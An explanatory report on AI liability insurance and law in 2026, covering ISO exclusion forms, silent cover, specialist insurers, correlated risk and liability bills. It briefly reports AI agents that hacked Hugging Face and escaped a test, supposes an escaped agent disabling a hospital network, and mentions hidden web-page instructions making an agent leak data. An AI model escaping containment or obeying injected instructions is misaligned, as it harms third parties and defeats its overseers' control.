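Most American businesses hold a commercial general liability policy, which pays if they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs. Insurers usually base these policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. About 82% of American property and casualty policies rely on ISO forms, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional forms that exclude generative AI from a policy's coverage.

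| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes libel, invasion of privacy and copying someone's work in an advertisement. An insurer that is mainly worried about libel by chatbots can use CG 40 48 and still cover physical injuries. CG 40 47 is much broader. If a start-up's counselling chatbot encouraged a suicide, a policy with that form would probably not pay the family or the start-up's lawyers.

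The forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that many American courts read broadly, so a toy shop that used a chatbot to write its safety instructions might lose cover for an otherwise ordinary accident. Software that only scores or sorts, such as a program that ranks loan applications, should fall outside the exclusions because it doesn't create content.

### What regulators have approved

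Insurers generally have to file new standard wording with state regulators. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies. In April 2026 The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

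The 80% figure measures permission to exclude AI, not how often insurers do it. AIG obtained permission but says it has no current plans to use it. The figure also leaves out the surplus lines market, where insurers cover unusual risks and don't need approval for their wording. Nobody has published a count of businesses that have lost cover.

Some exclusions go well beyond Verisk's. W. R. Berkley's wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and one version applies to policies that protect directors and professionals. As CSIS points out, a plaintiff's allegation could be enough to end the defendant's cover. Plaintiffs usually want an insurer to pay them, so this wording gives them a reason to leave AI out of the complaint. Courts would then see fewer of the harms AI causes.

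### How silent cover is ending

A policy that neither includes nor excludes AI gives "silent" cover, and the insurer may have to pay for an AI loss it never considered. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies claimed under ordinary property policies, and Lloyd's of London later required its insurers to state whether such policies covered cyberattacks.

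Silent cover for AI is probably still widespread. The broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, says general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". In a July 2026 report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent and unpriced. AIUC sells explicit cover for agents, so it benefits if customers worry about silent cover.

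Insurers are ending silent cover at a different pace in each type of policy, as Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* describes.

| Policy | What it normally covers | Treatment of AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Break-ins, stolen data, some fraud | The most stable; some insurers expressly add deepfake fraud |
| Technology errors and omissions | Failures of a technology company's product or service | Some insurers exclude AI outputs; others cover a list of AI risks |
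| Directors and officers | Claims against managers, often by shareholders | Several insurers exclude any use of AI |
| Employment practices | Discrimination and similar claims by workers | Several insurers exclude any use of AI |
| General liability | Injury, damage, libel | Insurers can add Verisk's exclusions |

A business can hold all five policies and still have a gap in coverage. Suppose a clinic's AI agent leaks patient records and injures a patient by telling them to take the wrong dose. The cyber policy may pay for the leak, but cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury, and CG 40 47 would exclude the injury from the general liability policy.

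In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, published a chart showing whether eight kinds of policy cover 14 kinds of AI risk. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This makes the market look worse than it is, because the total includes combinations that no one would expect to be covered, such as patent infringement under employment insurance. But the chart does show how much coverage for an AI risk depends on buying the right policy.

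Insurers will probably end silent cover for AI agents next. On 10 July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for agents, 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. A policy may also not pay for what an agent does if it defines a "user" as only an employee or contractor.

### What the specialists sell

Some insurers now cover AI explicitly. PYMNTS reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars. Three of the best-known sellers, Armilla, AIUC and Testudo, design and sell policies while other companies provide the money. Armilla's backers include Chaucer and Axis Capital, which operate at Lloyd's, a marketplace where syndicates of investors take on risks.

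| Seller | What the policy covers | What the seller checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that performs worse than promised | The model's performance, against an agreed measure |
| Armilla | AI errors, false outputs and some regulatory violations, up to $25 million | The quality and reliability of the AI system |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents, including data leaks, up to $50 million | An audit against its own standard, AIUC-1 |
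| Testudo | Lawsuits over a business's use of generative AI | The model's provider, what the business uses it for, and the business itself |

Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays what a company owes its customers when its AI performs worse than promised. For example, if a company promises that its mortgage-screening tool will make mistakes in no more than 2% of cases and the rate turns out to be 5%, Munich Re covers the payments due under that promise. This works because both sides can measure the error rate. It would be much harder to agree on an acceptable rate for a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

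Testudo can quote a price within an hour, its chief executive told Ross (2026). That is enough time to learn which model a business uses, but not whether its safeguards work. Testudo also scans American lawsuits for new kinds of claim and uses what it finds to advise customers, so it may help them even without testing their systems.

Other insurers are still deciding what to ask. In Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Panos Leledakis, who trains insurance advisers, says that insurers are considering a company's AI policies, access controls and staff training. But he could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive test.

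The new policies leave large gaps. AXA XL's policy covers companies that develop or run their own generative models but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT, which excludes most businesses. Even the highest limits are too low for some claims. A $50 million policy would cover less than half of the $110 million that a solar company wants from Google over a false AI-written search summary. It could have covered the C$812 that Air Canada had to pay a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong advice, or the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake fraud.

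### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 ways AI can cause a loss with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged from public documents whether the item covered the threat, excluded it or might cover it silently. Language models helped them find and check evidence, but people made every decision.

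| Position | Combinations | Share of those with a visible position |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No visible position | 969 | – |

The researchers counted a threat as covered if the seller's public description named it, so the 52.7% does not show that insurers cover half of AI risk. They warn that checking actual policy wording would produce a much lower share. They also weighted every item equally, so AIUC's policy counts as much as Verisk's exclusions, which thousands of policies could include. They coded Verisk's forms as excluding only three threats, although they expect the real effect to be wider, and one of W. R. Berkley's exclusions as excluding 39.

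Sellers of AI insurance specialise in different risks. Munich Re concentrates on model drift, the loss of accuracy when real-world data no longer resembles the training data. Armilla and some Lloyd's syndicates emphasise false outputs, while others focus on copyright disputes or autonomous vehicles. A business with several of these risks may need several policies.

Leung and colleagues sort the threats into those that insurers cover, those that older policies may cover without mentioning them, those that insurers exclude, and three that don't fit ordinary insurance. The first of the three is an agent that can see private data, read untrusted material and send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that make such an agent leak the data, so the researchers recommend changing the agent's design before buying insurance. The second is lying about a company's AI, which insurers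 have always excluded as deliberate wrongdoing. The third is the failure of a model that thousands of businesses share, which seems to the researchers to be the only new problem for insurance.

A companion study compared the threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, which appeared in none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers may prefer to cover drift because they can measure it. Reporting could also explain part of the mismatch, since a $25 million fraud is more likely to make the news than a gradual loss of accuracy.

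### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurers can survive a very large loss at one company, but they can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", according to Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by Asianet Newsable. If an update made a popular model misread drug doses, for example, every hospital that relied on it could face claims in the same week.

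Suppose an insurer has *n* customers, each with a probability *p* of making a claim this year, and the correlation between any two customers' claims is *ρ*. The standard deviation of the number of claims, which measures how far it tends to be from the average, is

√[*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)]

The table uses a 1% chance of a claim.

| Customers | Expected claims | Standard deviation, independent claims | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.1 |
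|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 315 |

When claims are independent, an insurer can predict its costs better as it adds customers, because the deviation falls from about 100% of expected claims to 10%. But a correlation of only 0.1 keeps the deviation above 300% however many customers the insurer adds. Most years might bring few claims, while a rare year might bring thousands. The insurer needs enough capital for the rare year, which is why cover for a shared model was so expensive in the earlier example of 1,000 customers.

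A failure in a widely used AI model could cause many claims at once, as a hurricane does. An insurer can limit how many houses it covers on one coast, but it often doesn't know which AI models its customers use. Model failures also have no obvious scale of severity, as Leung and colleagues note, whereas hurricanes can be compared by wind speed. The nearest precedent may be the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

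Businesses can reduce the risk by keeping a second provider's model ready, although some attacks work on several models. Insurers could also pass the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified event occurs. For storms, this can be a certain wind speed, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. A long outage might cause few claims, while a subtle error might cause thousands. The researchers expect insurers to start instead by capping or excluding losses that come from a single provider.

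### What OpenAI and Anthropic can insure

In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, though Semafor notes that the report's sources disagreed about the amount. Even $300 million would be only a fifth of the *Bartz* settlement and 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout estimates insurers could provide for one company. Insurers have apparently been willing to risk far less on a frontier developer than Trout thinks they could.

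OpenAI has considered insuring itself with some of the money it raised from investors, which totaled about $60 billion at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. CSIS reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have looked at setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the business it insures. A captive sets money aside for claims and can buy cover from outside insurers. But its staff ultimately work for the developer, so it is a poor substitute for an independent underwriter unless an outside insurer shares the risk and does its own checks.

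Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for the *Bartz* settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. EconoFact says it is unclear how much came from the company's own funds. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a maximum. If a court ruled that a model's outputs infringed copyright, thousands of business customers could invoke their indemnities, and the developer would bear the correlated loss.

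Anthropic warns in its S-1 of October 2026 that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to EconoTimes, the company adds that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. A cyber insurance executive at Liberty called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*). OpenAI's reported coverage limit suggests that the warning is accurate.

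Higher premiums might attract more capital, but they would not by themselves give insurers the expertise. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers could not evaluate frontier models because public tests had become too easy and developers restricted access to some models. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, which justifies keeping it from the public but not from a few vetted underwriters.

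California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not let insurers pay punitive damages or cover wilful wrongdoing, so those losses would remain uninsured even if insurers had unlimited money.

### What an exclusion does to incentives

An exclusion leaves the loss with the company that caused it. This removes moral hazard, but also the insurer's reason to monitor how the company uses AI.

Whether this makes people safer depends on how rich the company is and what sort of insurance it had before. Suppose a company runs a chatbot with a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm, and a $100,000 precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $250,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. The table shows how much the precaution would save the company if it always had to pay for the harm it caused, up to everything it owned.

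| What the business has to lose | No insurance | Full cover, same price whatever its care | Full cover, price follows its care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $25,000 | 0 | $250,000 |
| $1 billion | $250,000 | 0 | $250,000 |

Silent cover belongs in the middle column because an insurer that doesn't know it is covering AI can't charge less for careful use of it. If the insurer excludes AI, the business moves to the "no insurance" column. A rich business then takes the precaution, but a small one still skips it, and its victims lose the insurer that might have paid them.

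The exclusions of 2026 therefore remove little monitoring, since general liability insurers were not examining AI before. The greater loss will come later, because an insurer that excludes AI collects no claims data about it and has no reason to hire people who understand it. This makes it harder for the insurer to offer the well-priced cover in the last column.

A frontier developer can pay the damages from an ordinary lawsuit but not those from a catastrophe, and a $300 million insurance policy would hardly change that.

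### Who slows down

A lack of insurance does not appear to have slowed frontier developers, which can pay for most lawsuits themselves. After the report about its $300 million limit, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Astra. Anthropic grew rapidly with limited cover. When its growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz pointed to stronger competition, unpopular models and concerns about data retention.

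Their customers are more likely to slow down. CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. Its main example is from 2012, when Western sanctions cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil and Iran's exports fell sharply. Nearly all major oil ports required tankers to have that insurance, but a shop generally needs no policy to use a chatbot. A closer comparison is a start-up that can't sell its AI tool to a hospital because the hospital demands proof of insurance.

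In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who buy corporate insurance in six countries, over 90% said they needed protection against AI risks, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. This shows demand for insurance, but not that any business has given up AI for lack of it. Many businesses may also not yet know they have lost cover, because they will find out only at renewal or when they make a claim.

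Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, expects AI adoption to slow at first and then become safer, as businesses adopt audits and human checks to regain coverage. AIUC's audits are an early example. The new policies are still too small and recent to show whether this will happen widely.

Insurance pricing could eventually put pressure on frontier developers through their customers. Testudo already considers whose model a business uses when pricing its coverage. If insurers charged businesses noticeably more for using one developer's models after a series of accidents, that developer would have a commercial reason to make them safer, even if it never bought a policy itself.

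## Laws that would strengthen or weaken liability and insurance

Legislators can change how much pressure lawsuits and insurance put on AI developers without regulating the models themselves. They can make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause, require them to hold insurance, let courts act sooner, or make claims easier to prove. They can also shield developers from lawsuits. In December 2026, most of these proposals were still bills or ideas.

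| What would change | Proposal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much developers pay | Strict liability for severe harms | Idea, with a failed state bill |
| How much developers pay | AI LEAD Act, Hawley–Murphy bill, CLAIM Act | Two federal bills and a draft |
| Ability to pay | Compulsory insurance for catastrophes | Idea for AI, law for nuclear power |
| Timing | California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 |
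| Information | California's SB 53 | Law |
| Proof | EU's revised Product Liability Directive | Law, applies from 9 December 2026 |
| Proof | EU's AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Protection from lawsuits | Private certification | Idea, with related state and federal bills |
| Federal override of state law | Great American AI Act, Senate negotiations | Drafts |

### Making developers pay for more of the harm

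A 2025 bill in Rhode Island, S 358, would have applied strict liability, which Weil favours, to some injuries that AI systems cause to people not using them. The bill did not pass that year.

The federal proposals are narrower. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). That would settle nationwide a question that lawyers in San Francisco are still disputing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* says developers would be liable for defective design and failure to warn. But plaintiffs would probably still have to show what a safer design would have looked like.

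Two proposals from October 2026 concern AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators to face civil and criminal liability when their agents hack someone (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The main federal hacking statute applies to people who break in knowingly or intentionally, so a developer whose agent escapes from a test has a good defence today. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

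The case for both is that the victim of a hack never agreed to any terms and could not have contained the agent, while the developer could have. But criminal liability gives a company a strong reason to keep quiet about an escape, and other developers would then learn nothing from the accident. Liability for damages creates the same problem to a lesser extent.

### How nuclear operators pay for an accident

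Stricter liability does not help with a harm larger than the developer can pay for. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power, and dealt with it in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act now pays victims of a reactor accident in this order:

1. The operator's private insurance pays first. Since January 2024, each large plant has needed $500 million of cover.
2. If that runs out, the operators of all large reactors contribute, including those that had nothing to do with the accident. The maximum is about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, this layer holds about $15.8 billion.
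3. Liability stops at the sum of the two, about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to consider what more to do for the victims, but has not promised to pay them.

If an accident did $10 billion of harm, the insurer would pay $500 million and the operators would share the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. At the yearly maximum, the operators would take just over four years to pay their share.

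Under the Price-Anderson Act, a nuclear operator's insurance also covers anyone else who might be liable, such as a company that supplied a faulty valve, so suppliers do not each need their own policy. In the most serious accidents, operators also give up the defence that they took reasonable care. Much of this system is untested. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, and the other operators have never had to contribute. In 2024 Congress extended the act to 2065.

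Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the American cap on nuclear liability gets money to victims quickly but does not limit the harm itself. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times that cap.

The arrangement also gives nuclear operators a reason to watch one another. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects its own plants. The operators' mutual insurer requires its members to join the institute. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took those warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

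In the same paper, Trout proposes a similar regime for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable, and nobody else would be liable. The law would require insurance and cap total liability. He thinks a cap well above $200 billion would add little, because a developer facing a larger liability would do less business rather than take more care.

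Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the nuclear industry to share the cost. Five developers would have to contribute about $3.2 billion each to match the $15.8 billion that reactor operators could raise. The richest could afford it, but the fund would still cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion harm.

### A narrow insurance mandate

Trout later proposed an insurance requirement for frontier AI. It would apply to the few developers at the frontier and cover named catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or attacks with biological weapons. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high credit rating. A captive insurer that covers only its parent company would not count.

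He contrasts this with a mandate that covers many companies and many kinds of harm, with coverage limits of around $100 million. Insurers would compete to sell those policies and would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. Nobody would have much reason to study how a frontier model could cause a disaster.

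No insurer sells the policy that Trout wants. His industry contacts told him that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and that probably no one would sell cover much above $500 million. He therefore suggests that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers. If the developers refused, the government could force insurers to offer the cover jointly, at a higher price.

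At an annual premium of 10% of coverage, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The policy would add little to the money available to compensate victims of a catastrophe, since Anthropic already has $131 billion in cash. The main benefit would be an insurer with money at stake and the right to inspect. But a mutual with five competing members may find it hard to keep secrets or to discipline its largest member. The reactor operators mostly served different regions, so they lost little by helping each other.

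Trout answers three objections, including Schwarcz and Wolff's argument that nobody can price the risk. He concedes the difficulty but says a government agency would have it too, because most of the experts work for the developers. An insurer that cannot set an accurate price can still refuse cover until the developer adopts a particular safeguard.

Critics also worry that insurers would lobby to limit their customers' liability. Trout replies that plaintiffs' lawyers lobby too, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. This is somewhat reassuring, but AI developers are much richer than most companies were then and can lobby for themselves.

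The remaining objection is that effective private oversight could leave the government with no expertise of its own. Trout says private and government oversight can support each other, as when car insurers pressed the government to require airbags. His nuclear example fits that reply, but nuclear insurers have always worked alongside a regulator that can shut a reactor down, and an AI mandate would have no comparable regulator.

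### SB 1047 and lawsuits before a disaster

California came close to letting its attorney general sue a frontier developer before a disaster. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

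An early version of the bill let the attorney general seek penalties for poor safety practices even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic objected, and Wiener narrowed it. In the final text, the attorney general could seek a penalty if a violation had injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, and could ask for an injunction. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

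Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. His first objection has some merit, but a small model would rarely be the first to make a new kind of disaster possible.

Supporters liked that the attorney general would not need to find a victim or prove that a particular plaintiff was likely to be injured. But the final version still required an imminent threat, which someone would have had to recognise and prove. A state could have used it after agents escaped from a test, though it would have been much less useful against a model that showed no sign of danger before release.

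### SB 53 and evidence for later lawsuits

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

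SB 53 lets the state collect at most $1 million per violation, even after an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's revenue averaged $1 million every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a violation involving a model that used $1 billion of computing power could have been $100 million. SB 53 doesn't cap the damages an injured person can win in a tort suit.

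The required documents could make such a suit easier to win. Suppose a developer states in its published plan that it tests agents in a sealed environment. In March it reports to the state that an agent escaped. In April it releases a new agent without changing the environment, and in May that agent disables a hospital's network. The hospital can use the plan to show what the developer itself considered reasonable care, and the March report to show that the developer knew of the danger. The report accompanying the April release would show which tests the developer had done.

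California keeps incident reports out of its public records, so the hospital would have to obtain the March report through discovery. The hospital would at least know that the report should exist. An insurer could ask for the same report before selling a policy.

Voluntary documents can have a similar effect. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts could use a published standard, such as the federal government's AI risk management framework, as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do. Following common practice is not always a defence, either. In a 1932 case, a court found tugboats unfit because they had no working radio to receive storm warnings. Most tugs did without one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could save.

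A company can respond to the risk of liability by promising less in its safety plan. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about the plan but leaves the company considerable freedom over its contents. A vague plan is easier to comply with and gives a plaintiff fewer commitments to cite.

Schwarcz and Wolff think California was right to choose reporting over liability. They argue that if the government had started requiring companies to report cyberattacks twenty years ago, insurers would now know much more about which protections work. Weil and Arnold reply that disclosure achieves little unless somebody acts on it, just as decades of climate science did not by themselves make oil companies cut emissions. The two positions are compatible, because reports give courts and insurers better information and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to act on it.

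Other legislators have copied the disclosure approach. New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws, and a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require transparency nationally, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

### Easier proof in Europe

The European Union has gone further than the United States in making AI harms easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Frontier developers release new models often, so most of the models Europeans use should soon fall under the directive.

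The directive says that software is a product, including AI, whether it runs on the user's device or on the company's servers. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. As in American product liability cases, the injured person has to prove a defect and its link to the damage, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
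- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove that defence. The defence could matter a great deal for a model whose makers cannot explain its behaviour.

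Under the directive, a stranger can claim as well as a customer, and a third party's role in the damage doesn't reduce what the company owes. The family of someone killed by a chatbot's user would therefore find it easier to win compensation than in most American states, if they could show that the chatbot was defective. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or damage to a business's own property. European courts also rarely award punitive damages, so claims will usually be worth less than in America, though they will be easier to win.

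The separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for cases based on fault, would have filled some of these gaps. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Riedenstein.

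Supporters of the withdrawal wanted simpler rules that would encourage European companies to adopt AI. Kai Zenner, an aide in the European Parliament who had backed the withdrawn directive, told Riedenstein that small companies could suffer most without EU rules, because insurers might set the standards instead and charge more than those companies could afford. A victim whose case falls outside the product directive must now rely on national law, which varies across the 27 member states.

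### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball, who criticised tort law in his essays, proposes a partial replacement for it in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit the developer every year. While certified, the developer would be protected from tort suits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

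The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or claims under consumer protection and civil rights statutes. It would also not cover a developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still sue over the agents that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026. The protection would block many claims like those over Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge, unless the families could prove at least gross negligence. Ball suggests that legislators could weaken or remove the protection for the largest harms, for example those above $500 million.

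To stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could cancel a negligent body's licence, which would end protection for every company that body had certified. This penalty is clever but would be hard to use because it would also punish careful companies.

Ball's best argument is an analogy with electricity and the telephone. Nobody can sue a phone company over a fraudster's calls, and he thinks a company that sells general intelligence should not be liable for everything people do with it. He adds that juries without technical knowledge would set the first standards in whichever cases happened to reach them. Only about half of the money in tort cases goes to victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal vaccine compensation programme.

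The comparison is weaker than it looks because a phone company doesn't help a fraudster write the script, whereas a model can do much of the fraudster's work and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball himself notes that these older industries are among the most heavily regulated in America.

Weil and Arnold object that such a shield removes any reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a developer discovers a $20 million safeguard that would prevent $30 million of harm from misuse, but the certifying body has not heard of it. The developer would adopt the safeguard if it expected to pay for the harm, but if certification shields it from liability, doing so saves it nothing. Weil and Arnold would let a company use its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. This seems better while standards are so immature, since it still rewards a company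 for meeting them.

Several bills offer a similar exchange. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims, but it stalled that year. SB 3444, a 2026 bill in Illinois, would protect developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published safety reports. OpenAI supported it and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would require even less of developers than Ball would, because they could publish a report without any outside body approving their safety measures.

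Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals use AI in their work. In return, developers would have to publish their systems' specifications. Doctors and lawyers would stay responsible for checking the output, PYMNTS reports. This is reasonable when a doctor can recognise the AI's mistake, but less so as AI systems start to outperform the people who are supposed to check them.

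### Federal law and state tort claims

Tort law is mostly state law, so Congress can override it, and a statute's exact wording can decide whether it has. A federal boating statute barred states from enforcing a different "law or regulation". In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that people could still sue over injuries under state tort law. A statute on medical devices barred states from imposing different "requirements", and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Court held that the word included duties under tort law. A patient whose catheter had burst lost most of his claims because the federal government had approved the device.

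The main House proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published in June 2026. It would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The act would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. It would also make the disclosure rules in SB 53 and similar laws national, and require large developers to pay licensed private organisations to assess their safety. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

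Federal law can block some lawsuits even when the statute contains a clause preserving common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), which involved such a statute, the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal rules had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. If a federal agency expressly allowed AI developers to choose between several tests, a developer sued for choosing the wrong one could make the same argument.

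In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a different bill that would create a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They had not published the text, so its effect on tort claims was unknown. An earlier draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would also impose a duty of care but would let states offer more protection (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*).

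Supporters of overriding state law argue that fifty sets of rules on how to design and test the same model are expensive and may conflict. This is a good argument against fifty different testing statutes, but a weaker one against tort law, which mostly requires a company to pay for harm and leaves the design to the company. Ball partly accepts this distinction, since his own draft federal statute would override state rules on model development but preserve common law.

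Opponents of a federal override fear that Congress will remove state law and put nothing in its place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would have had roughly that effect. If an override covered tort claims, it would weaken insurance as well as liability.

Any of these federal bills not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The new bills would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.
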